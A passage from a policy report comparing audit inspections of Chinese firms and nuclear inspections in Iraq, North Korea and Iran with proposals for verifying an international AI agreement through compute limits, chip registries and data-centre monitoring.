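Seven of the eight audits had deficiencies, a rate that Williams called unacceptable, according to Nicodemus. A deficiency of this kind usually means that the auditor did not gather enough evidence for its opinion, and the company's accounts may still be accurate. Seven in eight is not a reliable estimate for Chinese audits in general, because the PCAOB deliberately looked for risky ones. Even with a random sample of eight, the true share could have been anywhere from about half to nearly all. The PCAOB said that the number of problems was typical of first inspections elsewhere. That suggests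 that the Chinese firms were no worse than other firms inspected for the first time, and that inspections are useful because they find such problems early.

### Has the access lasted?

By December 2025 the PCAOB had no finding of blocked access in effect against any country, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met China's chief securities regulator in Beijing in October 2026. He was the first head of the PCAOB to visit the mainland since the agreement, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). In 2022 it was still unclear whether inspectors could work on the mainland at all, as National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate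 Chinese Auditing Firms* noted.

Inspections have therefore continued for four years, but it is harder to know how complete they are. Roland (2026) reports in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. A visit by the chairman can't settle that question, because both governments prepare for such visits.

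The PCAOB has also had fewer resources to use its access. In July 2025 it barred a Hong Kong firm over audit work that included Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that had fabricated sales (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025)). Williams left that day. The PCAOB concluded 28 auditing cases worldwide that year before she left and only five afterward, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The SEC (2026) then approved a PCAOB budget 9.4% smaller than the previous year's. The PCAOB may become more active again, since it created a special enforcement unit for international cases in November 2026 (Ceresney, June and Flinn's *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (2026)). But when inspectors have less money or ambition, a state that has granted full access benefits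 without having to refuse anything.

American politicians could also weaken China's reason to cooperate. In July 2026 two Republican lawmakers asked the SEC to restrict listings by companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military (Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026)). Such restrictions may be justified, but they have nothing to do with audits. If Chinese companies expect to lose their listings even when their auditors accept inspections, Beijing gains less by continuing to allow them.

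### What could replace the stock listing for AI?

A regulator that wanted to copy the 2020 law for AI would need something that developers value and that it could withhold until their government admitted inspectors:

| What a state could withhold | Similarity to a listing | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to its market | The developer loses sales for as long as its government refuses | Anyone can still download a model with published weights |
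| Advanced chips | Few suppliers exist, and a developer can't replace them quickly | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Cloud services | The supplier can cut off a customer within a day | A large state can build its own data centres |

The EU could use access to its market as leverage against a developer from any country, but this wouldn't work on a company that already stays out of the EU. The United States has more influence over chips and cloud services, but it is doubtful whether its export rules cover cloud computing, so Congress might have to pass a new law first.

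Such a law would work only if a developer that admitted inspectors could then buy the chips. Under the 2020 law, a Chinese company could keep its listing once China opened the auditors' papers. The United States has limited chip sales to China mostly for military reasons, and inspecting a developer's safety practices would not remove those concerns. President Trump has also argued for selling chips to China because "If we don't sell them, they're going to make them themselves", according to Trivium China's *Turmoil at the Top*. The United States can't demand inspections in return for chips it would sell anyway, and China gains nothing by agreeing to inspections if the United States never sells them. If China does make its own chips, as Trump predicts, the threat of withholding American ones would also weaken over time.

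Foreign officials with nothing to offer get little access. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, reports that a delegation from a commission that advises the US Congress on China failed to meet some of China's leading technology companies in July 2026. The commission had urged tighter export controls, so the companies had little reason to meet its delegation. The visit was not an inspection, and no law required the companies to cooperate.

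A law for AI would also have to count in months, not years. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after 84 days. At that pace, a developer could release 13 generations of a model during a three-year count and eight during a two-year count. A shorter count would leave less time for companies to press their government and for both sides to work out procedures.

The comparison with AI is weakest on what the refusing state has to give up. Most audit papers had little strategic value for China. Letting Americans read how KPMG had checked an online retailer's sales did not make China weaker, whereas losing the listings would have hurt companies it cared about. If a developer's model can find flaws in any country's software, its government may want to use the model for espionage or defence, and may fear that a foreign inspector will learn how to counter it or steal it. Such a government could decide that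 secrecy is worth more than all the developer's foreign sales, even if the developer lobbied as hard as the Chinese companies did. The White House's reported request to keep new models from AISI suggests that governments can be cautious even with allies.

Inspectors might reduce the risk by testing the model in a secure room under the developer's supervision, much as China first hosted PCAOB inspectors in Hong Kong. But they would still learn what the model can do, which may be what the state most wants to hide.

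Market exclusion is more promising for ordinary commercial models, where the developer depends on foreign customers and its government has fewer secrets to protect. A state could follow Fischer's suggestion and withdraw its most sensitive models from foreign sale while opening the rest to inspection. That compromise was fair for company accounts, because American investors were no longer exposed to a company after it delisted and they sold their shares. Withdrawing a dangerous AI model from sale doesn't protect foreigners in the same way, because its owner can still use it against them.

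## Nuclear inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Showing inspectors its weapons sites is much riskier for a government than opening auditors' papers, which China could do without weakening its defences. Iraq admitted nuclear inspectors and obstructed them, North Korea expelled them twice, and Iran has kept them out of its most important sites since Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025.

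Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nuclear material isn't going to weapons. The state declares its facilities and material. Inspectors then measure the material, seal containers and install cameras, so they would notice if any material went missing between visits. They call the resulting unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Safeguards work well for declared sites but do little to find undeclared ones. Until 1991 Iraq passed its regular inspections while running a secret bomb programme, partly at a site the inspectors visited.

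### Iraq and the seized documents

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991. It required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and its missiles with a range of more than 150 km. The Council put the IAEA in charge of nuclear disarmament and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, and Iraq couldn't freely export oil until the Council agreed that it had disarmed. Iraq accepted these powers only because it had lost a war, and no overseer of AI has powers close to them.

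Iraq at first denied having a nuclear or biological weapons programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries driving away with equipment for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. In September a team of 44 people led by David Kay searched buildings in Baghdad and found documents on nuclear weapon design. When the team refused to give the documents back to Iraqi officials, guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

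The inspectors had a satellite phone, so they could tell journalists and the UN what was happening. The Security Council backed them, and Iraq let them leave with the papers once both sides had agreed to draw up a joint inventory. The inspectors won because the Council was united, the war was recent and the threat of another attack was believable.

Iraq had already created a bigger problem that summer by secretly destroying many of its banned weapons, along with records of them. When it admitted this in 1992, it couldn't prove how much it had destroyed. UNSCOM had to dig up fragments and compare them with import records. This worked well for missiles, and UNSCOM eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. The method was harder to use for chemical and biological agents, which leave much less to count.

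Inspectors had the right to enter any building, but they went four years without getting a full account, and they needed outside help to uncover the biological programme. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes and was President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than half a million pages of documents that it said he had hidden on a chicken farm.

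### The presidential sites and the departure of 1998

UNSCOM believed that the security services guarding Saddam were also moving documents and equipment to hide them from inspectors, so it started surprise inspections of those services. Iraq blocked some of these inspections and declared eight "presidential sites", with more than a thousand buildings, off limits.

The Iraqi government also tried to influence the Security Council's members. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021), a history that draws on Iraqi records, describes how the government publicised the suffering of Iraqis under sanctions to divide the United States from its partners. The campaign was effective because the suffering was real. In October 1997 France, Russia and China abstained on a resolution that threatened to restrict travel by obstructive Iraqi officials. Within a week, Iraq ordered the American inspectors out.

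In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated access to Iraq's presidential sites. Diplomats would accompany the inspectors, and the UN promised to respect Iraq's sovereignty and dignity. The inspectors found no banned weapons, but Iraqi officials had emptied many of the buildings beforehand. Iraq had delayed access for so long that it was almost useless, because the visits couldn't show whether anything had been there during the months of argument.

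Iraq stopped cooperating altogether that autumn, and resumed only under threat of bombing. In mid-December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams. He withdrew them for their safety because of the prospect of American and British air strikes, which began on 16 December. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back for nearly four years. People often misremember the withdrawal as an expulsion, and the media watchdog FAIR complained that one newspaper had repeatedly made this mistake.

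### Why did Iraq obstruct inspectors after disarming?

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new organisation, UNMOVIC, after the Security Council had offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. In under four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Iraq usually gave inspectors prompt access, though it was slower to explain its old programmes. UNMOVIC found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but it found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. In March 2003 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month.

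The weapons the invasion was meant to remove soon turned out not to exist (Helfont, 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*). Soldiers found some old, degraded chemical shells. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country and questioned its former leaders, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, but that Saddam had wanted to keep the ability to start again once sanctions ended.

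*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraqi leaders had two bad options when dealing with inspectors. Continued denial kept sanctions in place, but each new admission proved that earlier declarations had been false and also made relief less likely. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, gave Iraq even less reason to be honest by rejecting the view that sanctions should end once it had met its weapons obligations. The next year Congress made removing Saddam Hussein's government official US policy. Iraq could reasonably conclude that sanctions would continue whatever it showed the inspectors.

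Braut-Hegghammer also describes principal-agent problems, in which leaders can't be sure that subordinates follow orders or tell them the truth. An Iraqi official who had hidden files in 1991 might be afraid to produce them later, even if his superiors now wanted to cooperate. Outsiders tended to treat every missing document as Saddam's decision.

Saddam's fear for his own life probably explains much of the obstruction in the late 1990s. Inspectors looking for the people who hid weapons were also learning how his bodyguards communicated and where they worked. Another common explanation, that he wanted Iran to think he still had chemical weapons, fits the disputes over particular buildings less well, though he may well have valued Iran's uncertainty. Iraq also kept insisting publicly that it had no banned weapons, which would have weakened such a bluff.

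American and British officials thought that nobody would put up with such costly sanctions unless he had something to hide. UNSCOM had listed quantities of weapons it couldn't account for, and politicians began to speak of these as weapons Iraq had. They also quoted Kamel on the size of Iraq's past programmes, but rarely mentioned that he had told inspectors Iraq had destroyed the weapons. After 1998 no inspectors were in Iraq to correct this impression, and when UNMOVIC started to do so in 2003, many officials took its failure to find weapons as a sign of how well Iraq had hidden them.

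### Can inspectors serve as spies?

Iraq said the inspectors were spying for its enemies, and it was partly right. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN inspection teams for three years without telling UNSCOM. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes part of this operation. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to carry pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. According to the Post's sources, they hid antennas inside the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

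The Clinton administration had already confirmed a separate operation, which intercepted the radio traffic of Iraq's security services. UNSCOM knew about that operation and used the results to find out how Iraq was concealing things. Time describes monitoring gradually turning into espionage, as inspectors who couldn't get cooperation asked intelligence agencies for help. By March 1998 a trained operative from the Pentagon's intelligence agency had entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team.

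According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House didn't deny gathering intelligence, but its spokesman maintained that "everything" it did was to support UNSCOM. He would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known about it. Two months earlier, other officials had called the information a by-product of the inspectors' work and denied that it was part of a joint effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Intelligence for disarmament was hard to separate from intelligence for overthrowing Saddam, because the services suspected of hiding weapons also protected him. The bombing in December 1998 hit some of those services, which gave Iraq more reason to believe that inspectors picked targets.

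Iraq was already hiding its weapons programmes in 1991, five years before the technicians arrived with their antennas, so the secret operation doesn't excuse its earlier conduct. But the operation gave Iraq a good argument for excluding inspectors, and by early 1999 the Arms Control Association thought reports of it might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC at the end of that year. Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and paid them, whereas UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the UN. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return.

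These rules made spying harder but didn't rule it out. They also couldn't keep honest inspectors from learning sensitive information. Someone who has walked through an underground plant knows where the entrances are, and a state that expects an air raid has reason to worry about who else finds out. Inspectors can reduce this risk by accepting less detail, but with too little they can't be sure the state is complying. AI developers raise a milder version of this objection when they worry about evaluators who also work for a competitor.

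### North Korea and the refused special inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let safeguards begin until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, all in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant with small cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories, a method called environmental sampling.

The dust could reveal when the plant had operated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate. Separating the plutonium from the fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991, which contradicted the declaration. But they couldn't show how much plutonium North Korea had made, which might have been a few more grams or enough for a bomb or two.

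The IAEA thought the waste from the plant would help to answer this. American satellite images showed two places where North Korea seemed to be storing waste, one of which it had covered with earth and trees. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which lets it visit places outside its routine inspections when the information a state has provided isn't enough for it to do its job. North Korea replied that these were ordinary military sites and that the IAEA was acting on intelligence from an enemy. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

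The IAEA had a legal right to the special inspection, but its inspectors couldn't force their way in. Its board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May 1993 only asked the country to reconsider withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China abstained even on that. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In spring 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history, which destroyed much of the remaining evidence.

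In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its separation plant under IAEA monitoring, in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two new reactors less suited to making bombs. It didn't have to account fully for its past nuclear work until much of the construction was finished. The fuel it had just unloaded contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and keeping that fuel under seal was more urgent than learning what had happened in 1990. Critics said the deal rewarded a state for breaking the rules. The freeze lasted eight years, but the special inspection never took place.

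In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. In late December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The inspectors returned in 2007 under a new agreement. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors again. It conducted its second nuclear test the next month, and the IAEA has had to monitor the country from outside ever since.

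### Leaving the treaty, and the Additional Protocol

A state may lawfully leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if it gives three months' notice and explains which "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in January 2003 but claimed it needed to wait only one more day, because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. NPT members have never formally agreed on whether that was valid. Since most safeguards agreements end when a state leaves the treaty, a state can keep using equipment it acquired as a member after expelling the inspectors.

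In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and encouraged suppliers to demand their equipment back. This closes part of the legal gap, but nobody has found a way to enforce it against a state with nuclear weapons. When North Korea broke the inspectors' seals in 2002, it gave other governments a clear warning almost four years before its first nuclear test. An AI developer that left a voluntary arrangement might give no such warning.

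The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, after Iraq and North Korea had shown how little inspectors could learn from declared material alone. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit many of these places and take environmental samples at 24 hours' notice, or possibly two hours' notice if they are already at the site. The state can hide secrets unrelated to the inspectors' question, as long as the inspectors can still answer it.

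The Additional Protocol would have made Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s much harder to hide. Its major weakness is that states don't have to sign it. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. Each time, Iran could stop when its relations with the West soured.

### Iran and the strikes of June 2025

Iran began reducing inspectors' access long before its nuclear sites were bombed. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors can never recover the knowledge they lost as a result, including how many centrifuges Iran had made.

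On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure, after years of questions, to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day, and the United States joined later. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

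At first Iran seemed willing to negotiate. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes an Iranian draft from August, under which inspectors would have had to request each visit to an undamaged site separately. For the bombed sites, Iran would have sent a report within a month and then negotiated about access. Iran also rejected two experienced inspectors because they had taken pages describing the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna in May. The IAEA admitted this was a mistake but said the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. The United States bombed Fordow a month later, so by August Iran had good reason to be nervous about such papers, although excluding the two inspectors did nothing to make the site safer.

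Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency reached an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, and inspectors returned to many undamaged sites. But on 20 November the agency's board passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, which stopped all inspections for a time. Inspections resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

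### Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out

Iran blames the attacks for its suspension of cooperation in 2025, citing safety and the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), also argues that international treaty law lets a state suspend an obligation when unforeseen events have made it impossible to perform, or when circumstances have changed fundamentally. He points out that the IAEA withdrew its own inspectors because Iran was too dangerous.

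This argument is serious during an air war, when nobody should expect inspectors to enter a damaged tunnel. Iran also didn't cause the IAEA to leave in June 2025. But Najafi also claims that Iran has "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with a law that suspended cooperation. The IAEA holds that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement.

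The safety argument also doesn't explain everything Iran has withheld. Iran could have sent a written account of its uranium without letting anyone near the bombed sites. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, without success. Iran may fear that a list of its uranium locations would be used to choose targets. That would be understandable after two rounds of bombing, but it is an argument for secrecy more than one about inspectors' safety, and there is no obvious point at which it would stop applying.

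Iran has also used access as a bargaining chip. In September 2026 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This suggests that access is physically possible. The offer may be sincere, since a peace agreement could make access safer, but Iran also gains by demanding something in return for a duty it already has. An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing in Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, had already described the suspension as both a defence and an offensive strategy.

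### What the IAEA no longer knows

IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report from June, sets out what inspectors could not verify:

| Subject | What the IAEA last knew | What it can't establish now |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | An estimated 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which it had verified 432.9 kg | How much is left, and where |
| Centrifuges | It had access to the workshops until February 2021 | How many exist, and whether Iran is making more |
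| The new Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 | Its exact location, and whether it contains nuclear material |
| Planned reactors | Iran gave early design information until February 2021 | What Iran is planning to build |
| Undeclared sites | The Additional Protocol gave wider access until February 2021 | Whether secret nuclear work is going on |

The uranium is the most urgent problem. Weapons need uranium enriched to roughly 90%, and enriching it from 60% to that level takes comparatively little work. By the IAEA's measure, Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site. If so, the agency may still not know even roughly where the rest is, which could be enough for five bombs. It normally aims to detect a diversion of such uranium within a month, but by November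 2026 it had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months.

None of this shows that Iran is building a weapon, and much of the uranium may be under rubble. But the longer inspectors stay away, the harder it will be to tell whether uranium was destroyed in the bombing or moved, even if Iran eventually gives them full access.

In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical reason prevented inspectors from visiting the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran had not changed its position by the end of the month. Its nuclear chief,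 Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

### Satellites, sanctions and force

Satellite images are the IAEA's main substitute for access in Iran. In February 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. But Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that inspectors didn't know what the activity was. A lorry outside a tunnel might be removing uranium or clearing debris. Images are most useful for choosing where to inspect next, which is how the IAEA used them in North Korea, and they lose much of their value when the state refuses the visit.

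Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn more than inspectors, because they can intercept messages or recruit people inside a programme. But inspectors can rarely check how an agency knows something, and the agency's government may want a particular answer. In 2003, the IAEA was able to check letters about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger because it had the documents and access to Iraqi officials. It found that the letters were forgeries.

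The IAEA's board can also report a state to the Security Council, as it did with Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto any action by the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility". A similar referral in 2006 led to UN sanctions, but the Council agreed on Iran then.

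Resolutions can also make things worse in the short term. After the IAEA's board criticised Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. But if the board let breaches pass without comment, other states would conclude that they can ignore their obligations too.

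Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted far more monitoring in return for relief. The deal came nine years after the referral, and Iran built thousands of centrifuges in that time. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. The UN's sanctions returned in 2025. Iranian leaders now have to ask whether new concessions would bring lasting relief, much as Saddam's officials did in the 1990s. Congress offered Chinese companies better terms, because they could keep their American listings once inspectors had access to their auditors.

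Military force has the most immediate effect. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, and may have delayed an Iranian bomb considerably. But they also ended inspectors' regular checks on Iran's uranium, which had continued until days before, and gave Iran its best argument for not resuming them. Bombs are much less useful against a few hundred kilograms of uranium in movable containers than against a plant at a known location, and would be less useful still against copies of a model's weights.

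## How an international agreement on AI could be inspected

Iran had to accept nuclear inspectors because it had joined a treaty that required them. No treaty requires a state to let foreigners check its AI development, but researchers have worked out in some detail how such checks could be done. Their plans mostly deal with a government that signs an agreement and then cheats, and are less useful against one that refuses inspectors altogether.

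### Three proposals

Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They expect a cheating government to have plenty of money and expertise, but they assume that leaders on both sides badly want the agreement to succeed. Most of the mechanisms they describe need years of research, and until those are ready, they would rely on inspectors' physical access to data centres. Relying on access makes an early agreement more feasible, but a state could then block most of the checks by refusing to let inspectors in.

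*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to reveal a violation on its own. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The layers would be fairly independent against a state that cheats in secret, but much less so against one that refuses access, because a single decision to bar foreign inspectors can keep out the devices and sensors and prevent the interviews.

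Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition, and each verifies the other's compliance itself. Countries that stay out face export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their AI projects. The draft therefore provides a way to deal with a state that refuses from the start, unless that state is the United States or China. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

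### How large a training run to ban

An international agreement could ban training runs above a certain size, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

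Other researchers would allow much larger runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a limit, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long reaching each limit would take if every chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about half the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

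| Number of H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 231 days | 6 years | 634 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 231 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 231 days |

Satellites can reliably spot only data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more. A single smaller site would need over six years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in just over three weeks, and satellites would probably miss it.

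A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it may permit dangerous models. Scher and colleagues chose a low one because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. A low limit also gives inspectors some margin for error, because a government that broke it once might get only a modest model and would have to break it repeatedly to get far ahead.

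### Finding and counting the chips

Verification would begin with each state declaring its AI chips and data centres. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready for use, though they require many staff and can't monitor a site continuously.

The draft treaty bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about four years to complete a forbidden training run. The rule is strict enough to match the 10²⁴ limit, but many universities and small companies would have to move their chips to monitored sites.

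Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer would show that the chip is near the server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart worry that someone could extract the key and use it to fake the chip's location, so this method needs better-protected chips than most in use.

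New chips are the easiest to trace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear product. He proposes a registry of numbered chips, with random audits to check that they are in their recorded locations. The samples can be small, since if 1% of a country's registered chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

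Tracing the supply chain for advanced chips depends mainly on the countries where the companies in it operate, so a state that imports the chips could do little to stop the tracing. A state that makes its own could keep inspectors out of its factories, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that others could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. About a thousand of those could break the 10²⁴ limit in three weeks. But Epoch used public sources, and the manufacturers' sales records would probably identify many of the missing owners.

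Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who uses it. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The government wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries. A registry for an AI agreement would have to list cloud companies' customers as well as chip owners.

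### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. One way to do this is compute accounting, in which a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work.

Scher and Thiergart find limits on data transfer especially promising. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but let very little data leave the group. This would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. It would work better for enforcing a high limit on training compute than a low one, because 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about six months.

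Another option is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. It would save samples of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work, and its casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later Baker and colleagues still listed designing suitable monitoring devices as an unsolved problem. They expect that a state could get around all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

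*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, suggesting that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states need not wait for new devices, because human auditors inside the leading laboratories could look for forbidden training in the records most AI companies already keep of employees' screens, keystrokes and experiments. This would probably work well against a company that breaks the rules in its own offices, but a government that planned to cheat would more likely do so elsewhere. Few governments would also let a rival read their leading company's keystrokes.

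If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the draft treaty calls for the chips to be switched off and for continued checks that they stay off. The operator can cut the power while inspectors watch, so the chips don't need a built-in remote switch. This is why Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient today, even though most of the monitoring technology isn't ready. Their view assumes that inspectors will have continuous access and that states will accept that useful chips may stand idle.

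### Undeclared data centres

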